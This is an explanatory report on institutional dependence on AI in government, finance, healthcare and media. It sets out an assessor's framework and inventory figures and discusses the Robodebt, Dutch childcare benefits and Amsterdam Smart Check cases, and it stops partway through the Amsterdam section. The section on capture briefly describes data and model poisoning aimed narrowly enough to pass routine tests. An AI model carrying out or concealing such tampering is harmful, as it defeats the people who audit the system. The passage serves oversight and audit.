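# Dependence on AI in government, healthcare, finance and the media: how to judge it, and what failure or capture would mean

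## What it means for an institution to depend on AI

An institution depends on an AI system when it can no longer do some part of its work acceptably without that system. This is different from using the system heavily or trusting it. A hospital may run software on every patient and lose only some convenience if the software becomes unavailable. A bank may be unable to make payments without a model that its staff never discuss.

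This work falls into five functions. Internal operations are drafting, summarising and routing documents, and writing code. Triage is sorting cases by urgency or suspicion, so that staff look at some patients, claims or tips before others. Credit is deciding who may borrow and on what terms. Content distribution is deciding which posts, videos and articles reach which people, and access to information covers what people get back when they type a question.

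### How the systems produce an output

Four kinds of AI system do this work. Rule-based automation, such as a program that stops a payment when the claimant reaches pension age, does not count as AI in this sense.

A scoring model turns the details of a case into a number. Its developers collect past cases with a known outcome, such as old benefit claims that auditors marked as right or wrong, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's weights until its numbers match those marks as closely as possible. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, calls this "supervised learning" in its glossary. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each detail of a new claim by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.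 The number has no effect until somebody sets a threshold and decides what happens to cases that cross it.

A ranking system scores many items for one person and sorts them. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to click, watch to the end or reply. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the operator chose, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. If the operator raises the weight on replies, the feed changes even if nobody has posted anything new.

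AI assistants are built on language models, which produce text one word fragment at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment based on all the text so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true, though many products first run a search and give the model the pages it finds.

An agent is usually a language model in a loop with tools. A surrounding program treats the model's text as an instruction, such as to look up a record or send a letter. The program carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction. Unlike a score or a draft, which somebody still has to act on, an agent's output is often a completed action.

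### A benefits office in three stages

An imaginary benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and employs 40 caseworkers, who can each check 25 claims a week from the file. The office buys a model that scores every claim from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to contain an error.

At first the caseworkers read the file, form a view and glance at the system's score. This is use, because they consult the system but base the decision on their own view. Then the office changes its default so that claims scoring below 70 go straight to payment and claims scoring 70 or above go to an investigator. Caseworkers may override the sorting, but they seldom do. This is reliance, because the score now normally determines what happens to a claim.

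A signature on a form is poor evidence of whether an official made a decision or relied on AI to make it. US federal agencies need to tell the difference because the White House budget office's rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), require extra precautions when an AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. A later memorandum from the government's personnel office, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (OPM, 2026), says officials should identify what in fact supplies the justification. An official who reads the underlying record, and would reach the same result from the source documents alone, is using AI without relying on it. An official who approves outputs without that reading, or whose written reasons merely restate the AI's output, is relying on it whatever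 the form says. The EU's top court reasoned similarly about credit scores in 2023. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, and they treated the score itself as the automated decision.

OPM's approach has a weak spot, which is that it looks for the answer in the documented record. A caseworker who saw "82" before opening the file may quite sincerely find grounds for suspicion in it, and the record will look independent. Counting how often staff agree with the system does not help either, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out, because people also agree with advice they never needed. Experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, and then measure how far it moves:

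weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a caseworker first puts the chance of an error at 30%, sees an AI score of 70% and settles on 60%, they have moved 30 of the 40 points towards the score, which gives a weight of advice of 0.75. This measures how much the caseworker relied on the score, but not whether relying on it was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the usual definitions, under which following incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Reliance is not a fault in itself, since an office that follows a good score by default may treat claimants better than one that does not.

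Dependence develops later and is harder to notice. Suppose 200 claims a week score 70 or above. Eight caseworkers can investigate those, so the office leaves vacancies unfilled until only ten caseworkers remain. It still processes 1,000 claims a week, so outsiders see no change. But if the score becomes unavailable, ten people can check only 250 claims a week, and the backlog grows by 750 a week. Firms in this position "preserve throughput while losing recovery capacity" (*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, 2026).

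The office could in some sense do the work by paying everybody without checking, but whether that is acceptable depends on a standard it has to set beforehand. Financial regulators in the UK use the term impact tolerance for the longest or largest disruption to a service that an institution has decided it can accept. If this office has decided that no claimant may wait more than three weeks, the disruption can last about one week before new claimants would have to wait longer than that. A claim that arrives later has more than 750 others ahead of it, which is over three weeks' work for ten people.

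Writers on individual users define dependence differently. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" for single lapses and "overdependence" for a standing pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgement. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which concerns software engineers, treats dependence as a functional adaptation in which people build a tool into their routine because it saves effort. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on conversations with language models, are closer to the institutional sense, since they exclude even very extensive use while the person's other resources remain available and functional. None of these definitions fully applies to an institution, because an office can lose its capacity even when each remaining member of staff keeps theirs. An office that needs forty caseworkers and has ten left has lost capacity,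 even if those ten are as skilled as ever.

It also matters whether the office depends on a particular supplier or on having a score at all. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on UK financial firms, calls a dependency substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI path within its impact tolerance, and irreducible if neither is possible. The benefits office might find a second supplier of scores within days but still be just as unable to work without a score.

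### Stopping, erring and capture

An AI system fails when it stops, or when it keeps running but gives wrong outputs. It is captured when someone other than the institution and the public it serves gains lasting influence over what the system outputs or permits. An institution that tests for one of these three problems learns very little about the other two.

It is easier to notice when an AI system stops than when it fails in other ways. An institution can test how much it depends on the system by deliberately switching it off and measuring how much work staff get done without it and how long they can keep it up.

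That drill would not reveal errors that go unnoticed. Suppose the office begins to receive many claims from self-employed people with irregular incomes, who were rare in the data used to build the model. Every claim still gets a score on time and the service monitors show no fault, but the scores for these people are wrong. Shelby calls this silent degradation and considers it the characteristic failure of AI systems. To detect it, the office has to test the model on cases whose answers it already knows and compare scores with what later turns out to be true. Of the claims that score 80, for example, about 80 in 100 should contain an error. The office must also investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims, because it otherwise pays them without learning which contained errors. And it needs to decide in advance how many errors amount to a failure. Shelby concedes that all this is much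 harder when the office uses the model through a supplier's interface and the version may change without notice.

A captured system can pass both tests. For example, the contractor who runs the investigations might earn a fee for each one and quietly get the threshold lowered from 70 to 65. The system would keep running, its scores would be as accurate as before, and each extra investigation would look defensible on its own. Only someone who asked who moved the threshold and who gained from it would find the problem. Outsiders can do something similar through what the FSB's glossary lists as data and model poisoning, which means manipulating the training data or the model's parameters. If an attacker targets only a narrow class of cases, the system may still score the office's test cases correctly. The test for capture therefore starts with who can alter the data, the weights, the threshold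 or the instructions, and what record remains when they do.

Not every outside influence is capture. When a legislature openly orders a lower threshold, for example, the public is steering its own institution. The categories can also overlap, because a supplier that can stop a service the office cannot do without has considerable influence over the office, even if it never changes the model.

### What an assessor asks, in order

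An auditor, regulator or manager who wants to judge a particular institution can work through six questions.

1. What is in use? Shelby observes that AI often enters below the level at which firms catalogue their services, inside a vendor's product or through a team that wires it into a workflow. Official definitions can leave gaps too. The US federal definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor, according to the law firm Wiley's note *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

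2. What does it settle? The assessor takes a sample of finished cases and traces each one back to whatever supplied the reason for the outcome. This separates use from reliance.

3. Do people catch its errors? The thing to measure is what *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calls verification capacity, the ability of staff to detect a specified error without the automated checker. A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms beside it. For the most exposed organisation in that paper's analysis, accepting false alarms at a rate of 20 per cent instead of 5 lifts detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, and nobody has become any more skilled.

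4. How long can the work go on without it? The answer depends on the fallback, meaning the way the work gets done while the system is unavailable. Shelby's rule is that a fallback which exists in a document, without staff who can still do the job and who practise it, is not a control at all.

5. Who can change its behaviour? The list includes the supplier, the institution's own administrators and anyone who provides the data, and it should cover lawful changes as well as break-ins.

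6. Could the institution go back? This concerns exit, the permanent replacement of a system or its supplier. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, and advises them to consider contract terms against lock-in to one vendor. A contract does not bring back thirty caseworkers, however. *AI Debris* (2026), which deals with what failed systems leave behind, makes the point that removing a system does not restore the human capacity it displaced. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw the same line for whole societies: delegation alone is no permanent loss of control while people keep the right to decide, something to replace the system with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

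Asking the questions in this order saves effort. Nobody can trace what an unlisted system decides, and an institution has little reason to rehearse losing a system that decides nothing and does no essential work. An institution may do well on the fourth question and badly on the sixth, for example if retired caseworkers agree to come back for a month but not permanently.

### Why the most visible system may matter least

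Everyone in the benefits office uses an AI assistant to draft letters, and it comes up in every staff meeting. Without it, the letters would take longer and perhaps read a little worse. The office also has a model that sorts scanned post into the right case files. Nobody has mentioned it since the week it was installed, and the clerks who used to do the sorting have left. When that model stops, payslips and medical certificates no longer reach the claims they belong to, and every claim that needs one stalls.

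Shelby gives a similar pair of examples from finance. A customer-service assistant is highly visible and important to its service, but the firm keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take over, so the dependency is degradable. A model that monitors transactions has replaced an older rules engine. If the firm has scrapped that engine and has no other non-AI path, the dependency is irreducible. These examples are stylised and do not show how common either situation is, but they show that the difference lies in what the firm kept, which a count of users does not measure. If the firm later trims the contact centre to save money, the assistant becomes a serious dependency even though the software has not changed.

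Several small uses can also add up to dependence. The letter assistant, the post sorter and the claims score may all run on one supplier's model, so that a single outage would stop all three. An assessor who examines each system separately will miss this. Financial authorities have more practice at such assessments than most, but so far they have found it easier to collect data on AI adoption than to judge how critical a service is. When the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, it found little evidence that they were examining in depth whether firms could replace the AI services they use.

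## Counting the AI systems in use

No single document lists every AI system an institution uses. The assessor has to compile the list from records that others keep for other purposes: official inventories, regulators' surveys, supplier registers, purchase records and answers from staff. Each is incomplete, but a system missing from one often appears in another.

### Official inventories

The US federal government publishes one of the fullest lists of AI uses. Each agency's chief AI officer keeps an inventory of "use cases", the purposes for which the agency uses AI, and the White House budget office (OMB) combines these inventories once a year. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 use cases, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

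The growth rate of that number depends on which 2024 total is used. GovExec reports a rise of 105 per cent, from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent. The lower figure matches the 2024 total of 2,133 given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Without NASA, which listed 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, the 69 per cent rise falls to about 51 per cent. A NASA spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributed the agency's jump to changed reporting, chiefly of research projects, rather than to any major change in its work.

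Many of the 3,611 entries in the inventory are not in use, because it includes plans, pilots and retired systems. Among entries for which agencies gave a stage, Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent were in pilot or pre-deployment. The Department of Justice listed 315 entries, of which 188 were active, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*.

Other systems are in use but not listed. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies may leave out national security uses. According to Brookings, the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office set up in 2025. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* notes that the Justice Department withheld some information because of restrictions on sharing it.

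An annual list also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 use cases in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later told a conference that it had 139 approved ones, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security revised its list mid-year, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the two versions. The January list showed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, though it had been running since June 2025. The department also deleted the entry for an assistant that had helped airport security staff answer queries since December 2024. It gave no reason, so a reader cannot tell whether the tool is still running.

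The UK has a narrower scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which central government bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. It does not cover tools that staff use only among themselves. The standard includes rule-based automation, so the number of records is not a count of AI systems.

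### The "high-impact" label

OMB labels a system "high-impact" if it meets OMB's "principal basis" test. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* lists patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment among the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. An agency can decide that the presumption does not hold in a particular case.

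Agencies applied the high-impact label to 445 use cases in the 2025 inventory, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. They classified another 110 as presumed high-impact but found not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she considers much easier to determine.

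Friedler's test would count more systems, including many that staff consult and then ignore. OMB's test better separates reliance from use, but it leaves the judgement to the agency that would have to do the extra work. The government's personnel office has already given agencies some latitude in hiring by advising that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

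So far the wording has changed few existing labels. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, and agencies kept a high-impact label on 85 per cent of those flagged as risky under the Biden administration's rules. They downgraded 32, including systems that use machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. They gave "principal basis" as the reason for more than half of the 32 downgrades.

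An agency may label a use high-impact without having done the required work. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on managing risk. The tax service's inspector general examined five high-impact models that help choose which returns to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no record of data-quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). In the revised Homeland Security list, the border agency downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identity without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had already published. An assessor can start with the labelled uses, but should examine the 110 rebutted cases just as early.

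### What regulators learn by asking firms

Banks and insurers do not publish inventories like these, so regulators send them questionnaires. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have run four of these surveys in the UK, and published the latest, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022. These figures are weaker evidence of growth than they appear, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions both changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out.

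Of the 105 firms that also answered detailed questions about agents, 80 per cent had deployed some. These agents mostly advise staff. Some 46 per cent of the 105 had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22 per cent had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2 per cent had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9 per cent expected to let agents make trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the next year.

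The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2 per cent, but that was a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so we can't convert one into the other or tell from them whether anything changed. In 2024, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55 per cent of use cases and fully autonomous decisions in 2 per cent, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. If 100 firms had 50 systems each, and two of those firms each ran one autonomous agent, then 2 per cent of firms would have such an agent but only 0.04 per cent of systems would be one.

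Asking whether a firm uses AI at all produces wildly different answers depending on who is asked:

- The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey in which 21 per cent of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI.
- Finastra, a software supplier, questioned executives at large institutions and found that all but 1 per cent of UK finance firms used it, as Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports.

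Both surveys could be right. The government survey included many small firms, and across the economy larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Finastra also sells to the firms it surveyed and has a commercial interest in the results.

The percentage of firms using AI also does not show how the systems are distributed among them. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems reported in the 2026 survey and 62 per cent of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If the other 186 firms each adopted one minor tool, the percentage of firms using AI would approach 100 without much change in how the sector works.

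### Hospitals and newsrooms

The federal inventory gives a partial count for healthcare. Brookings found 166 use cases supporting health and medical services at Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, and 89 at the Department of Health and Human Services. Most American hospitals belong to neither department, so the assessor has to count their AI systems by combining sources that measure different things.

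The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list shows which products companies may sell, but not which hospitals bought them or whether doctors have ever used them. It also generally leaves out software that takes notes during consultations, because the FDA does not usually regulate it as a medical device. Hospital surveys fill part of this gap by asking whether a hospital has any predictive model in its records system. However, a hospital that predicts missed appointments and one that scores every inpatient for sepsis will both answer yes.

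Newsrooms have no public register of AI systems, and most of what outsiders know comes from surveys of journalists. These surveys count people who say they use a tool, so they are a poor guide to the systems a publisher runs. For example, a reporter who uses an AI assistant to transcribe interviews may know nothing about the ranking system that arranges the home page. A publisher's own list would also leave out the feeds and search engines that bring its articles to readers, since other companies run them.

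| Sector | Latest count | Unit counted | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 3,611, of which 445 high-impact | Use cases, including pilots and retired systems | 2025 inventory, updated April 2026 | Agencies, through OMB (GovExec) |
| US federal healthcare | 166 at Veterans Affairs, 89 at Health and Human Services | Use cases supporting health and medical services | 2025 inventory | Agencies, through OMB (Brookings) |
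| UK finance, any AI | 86% of 196 | Firms | October 2026 | Bank of England and FCA (DIGIT) |
| UK finance, agents | 80% of 105; 2% with broad autonomy | Firms | October 2026 | Bank of England and FCA (DIGIT) |
| Newsrooms | No official count | – | – | – |

### Suppliers, invoices and staff

An institution's register of suppliers is a good place to start, because so much AI comes from outside. In the 2026 UK survey, third parties supplied 39 per cent of reported systems and 53 per cent of the highly material ones. But a register lists companies and contracts, so it may not show AI that a supplier has added to a product bought years ago. Members of the AI Consortium, a group convened by the Bank of England, discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The supplier may also depend on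 another company's AI. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) therefore advises firms to map this indirect exposure along with their own use, which in practice means asking each supplier which AI its service relies on.

Purchase records miss free tools and anything the institution's own staff built. *AI in Action*, an official summary of the 2024 federal inventory, reported that about half of all use cases were developed in-house. Among systems in full deployment in 2025, Brookings found that 28 per cent were built purely in-house, though most entries did not include this information. An invoice may also name a supplier other than the system's developer. The FBI, for example, gets some of its models through cloud providers because of the cost of buying directly from developers, so a search of its payments for developers' names would miss those models.

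Staff are often the only source of information about AI tools that nobody approved. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 92 per cent said their institution had at least one language model developed or running outside formal governance. The technology companies SAS and Microsoft took part in the research, and "at least one" could mean a single forgotten experiment. The survey still suggests that a bank's official list of AI systems will probably be incomplete.

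Asking someone to go through each step of a piece of work they have finished works better than asking "do you use AI?", because some people will not admit to using a banned tool and others will not realise that a familiar program contains AI. Network logs of visits to AI assistants provide a check on the answers, except where staff use their own phones.

### One large system against fifty small ones

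Even a complete list would not show how much an institution relies on AI, because entries can represent very different amounts of use. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 entries in the federal inventory. More than three quarters of the major federal agencies have each given at least one chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, which an agency could record as a single use case.

Suppose the imaginary benefits office is one of 100 in the same ministry that all use the same claims score. At 1,000 claims per office each week, the score is used on 100,000 claims a week. The ministry also has 50 small tools, each used in 200 decisions a week, for a total of 10,000. The inventory would list 51 systems, but the claims score alone would account for 91 per cent of the decisions.

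The gap widens if we count only the decisions that a system settles. In each office, 800 of the 1,000 claims score below 70 and go straight to payment, or 80,000 across the ministry. If staff accept one in ten of the small tools' suggestions without checking, those tools settle 1,000 decisions. The claims score then accounts for almost 99 per cent of the decisions settled by systems.

If the ministry bought fifty more small tools of the same kind, its inventory would nearly double, but the number of settled decisions would rise only from 81,000 to 82,000. If it instead raised the threshold for investigation so that another 100 claims per office went straight to payment, that number would rise by 10,000 and the inventory would not change.

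The stakes of a system's decisions matter as well as their number. Until this year, US immigration officials had a model that scored people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. A tool like that could matter more than one that sorts a million letters, even if officials used it only a few times a week. So for each system on the list, the assessor needs to record how many decisions it influences, how many of those it settles, and what a wrong decision would do to the person concerned.

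## Benefit, tax and policy work in government

When a public office automates a decision about somebody's benefits or tax, the decision usually passes through five steps, and a person could in principle stop a mistake at each one.

1. Data matching. The office compares what a claimant reported with records from elsewhere, such as employers' returns to the tax authority. An official could notice that the two records cover different periods.
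2. A rule or a score. Software picks out the cases that look wrong. A caseworker could open the file before anyone contacts the claimant.
3. The letter. The claimant could put the matter right, if the letter explains the problem and gives a number to call.
4. The debt or refusal. An official with the authority to decide could look at the evidence and decline to issue it.
5. The appeal. A tribunal could overturn the decision, though usually only for the person who appealed.

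Correcting a mistake at the first step protects everyone it would have affected. By the fifth step, the office may have sent thousands of letters, and many recipients may have paid without objecting.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Officials drew it up in late 2014 and early 2015, piloted it in 2015 and rolled it out in 2016, with debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

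The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a short procedure. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. It then compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded repayment.

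For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job, and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings, reporting all of this correctly. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging therefore adds A$1,000 of false income to each fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. Assuming for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department would claim back A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing. The average is also A$1,000 too low in each fortnight of work, but this does not offset the debt because the department paid no benefit then.

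Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the debts for the official inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that steady income is a poor assumption for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially poor for students, whose academic year spans two tax years. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he had warned about the practice in 2017, although he thought at the time that the department could not possibly have done it.

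Before the scheme, the department found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year and had the staff to investigate about 20,000. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Recipients now had to do the checking, which meant finding old payslips and bank statements and submitting them online. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no contact number. The department hired temporary staff to handle the enquiries, but they lacked the expertise to resolve them.

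So a person could have stopped a false debt at the second step by asking the employer for payslips, and the third step barely functioned. The best opportunity to prevent false debts came earlier. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

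The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that April that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in the policy department in 2015. It classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

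The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. About four in five therefore took place after the point when the inquiry thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the department running the scheme carried on using it in others.

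The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, shortly after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the process broke the law. It later cancelled or refunded the averaged debts and settled a class action. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

Sources differ on how many people were affected. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* says 526,000 people received debt notices. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's page, gives 453,000 people and A$1.7 billion in asserted debts. According to the same page, the inquiry put the net cost to the government at A$565 million, for a scheme that was supposed to save A$1.5 billion.

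### Does Robodebt count against AI?

One could object to using Robodebt here because it was rule-based automation carrying out an unlawful policy, and the objection is right about the technology. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the inquiry described a rigid set of business rules that would stay in place until a person changed them. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had considered AI and consulted Data61, the data science arm of the national research agency, which warned that the data might not be good enough. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* also says that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. It is therefore no evidence of how often scoring models or language models make mistakes.

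Better software would not have made averaging lawful. But an unlawful rule does much less damage when an office can apply it only 20,000 times a year and an investigator looks at each case. Those investigators would have had a chance to notice that the debts were wrong.

The department needed Robodebt to raise debts quickly, not to pay benefits. Handling 20,000 cases a week under the old process would have taken about fifty times as many investigators. An assessor could easily miss this kind of dependence, because benefits would still be paid if the software stopped. But the department would lose the savings it had budgeted for, so officials had a strong reason to keep the software running after they had heard that it was wrong. An office that writes a model's expected savings into its budget can end up in the same position.

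A model trained on cases that investigators had properly checked might have done better, because it might have learned that a yearly average means little for a student who worked one summer. But its mistakes would have been harder to challenge. Anyone with a calculator can show what dividing by 26 does to a seasonal worker, while a claimant would struggle to show that a model has given the wrong weight to one of its inputs. The inquiry also worried that future programmes using more sophisticated AI could do even more harm, because of their speed and scale and because their errors would be harder to find.

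The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny, and a body with the power to audit them. The government accepted every recommendation at least in principle. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed on the framework or the audit body. It also described a current programme in which reviewers, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that description is accurate, people can appeal, but nobody reviewing the appeal can make a different decision. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney is more positive about the reforms as a whole, arguing that they protect individual rights better than before but do little about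 the structural reasons why such schemes arise.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case does involve a learned model. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and parents had to repay large sums. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the evictions, mental illness and divorces that followed. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

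From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to examine. A press article on file with the Maryland General Assembly reports that the authority developed the criteria itself. The criteria included nationality, and the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. According to Amnesty International, the model learned from experience without meaningful human oversight, which produced a discriminatory loop.

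To see how such a loop can work, suppose that two groups of 1,000 claimants each make 100 incorrect claims. Officials randomly select 300 claims from the first group and 100 from the second to check, and find about 30 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If the model's developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, they will record an error rate of about 3 per cent for the first group and 1 per cent for the second. The retrained model will then send even more of the first group's claims for checking, although the two groups are equally accurate.

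A civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand, which formally put a person at the second step. But Amnesty International found that the civil servant received no information about why the model had flagged the case. They could look for something wrong in the file, but they could not judge whether the suspicion had been reasonable.

It is harder to establish how much of the harm the model caused. The wrongful accusations began around 2005, years before the model existed, and continued until 2019. Officials and the laws they applied determined how severely parents with incomplete paperwork were treated. The model affected who came under suspicion, and it sent a disproportionate number of foreign nationals into a process that was already ruining people.

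Other parts of the Dutch government have used similar profiling. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) cites checks on students' living-away-from-home allowance, which selected students with a migration background more often. It adds that official registration of such systems lags, so nobody knows how common they are.

### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. It replaced only the first screening by staff, and an investigator would review each flagged application before the city refused it. Being flagged still mattered to applicants, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

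Amsterdam gave journalists the code for its welfare fraud algorithm and ran their tests on its confidential data. Most of what follows comes from the resulting analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Rotterdam had told the same journalists that it never tested whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about an applicant, none of them explicitly gender or ethnic background, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's manual screening flagged only about 7 per cent of the people it covered.

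Whether the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants fairly depended on which question one asked:

| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Of those it flagged, what share did not warrant investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Of those who did not warrant investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

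On the second question the model looks harder on Dutch applicants, since its suspicions about them were wrong more often. On the other three it looks harder on non-Dutch applicants. The last row is known as the false positive rate, and a short formula shows why the rows conflict:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × w / (1 − w) × h

Here p is the share of a group that warrants investigation, w is the share of flags that are wrong (the second row), and h is the share of cases warranting investigation that the model flags. The table implies that p was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants in these data and 60 per cent for non-Dutch ones. So even if w and h had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. A city can equalise only some of these measures unless the groups have the same p or the model makes no mistakes.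 The values of p also came from caseworkers' past judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

Amsterdam decided to equalise the third row, to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. It reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among applicants who had not. Most of the gap disappeared on the test data. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, written before the pilot ended, listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach.

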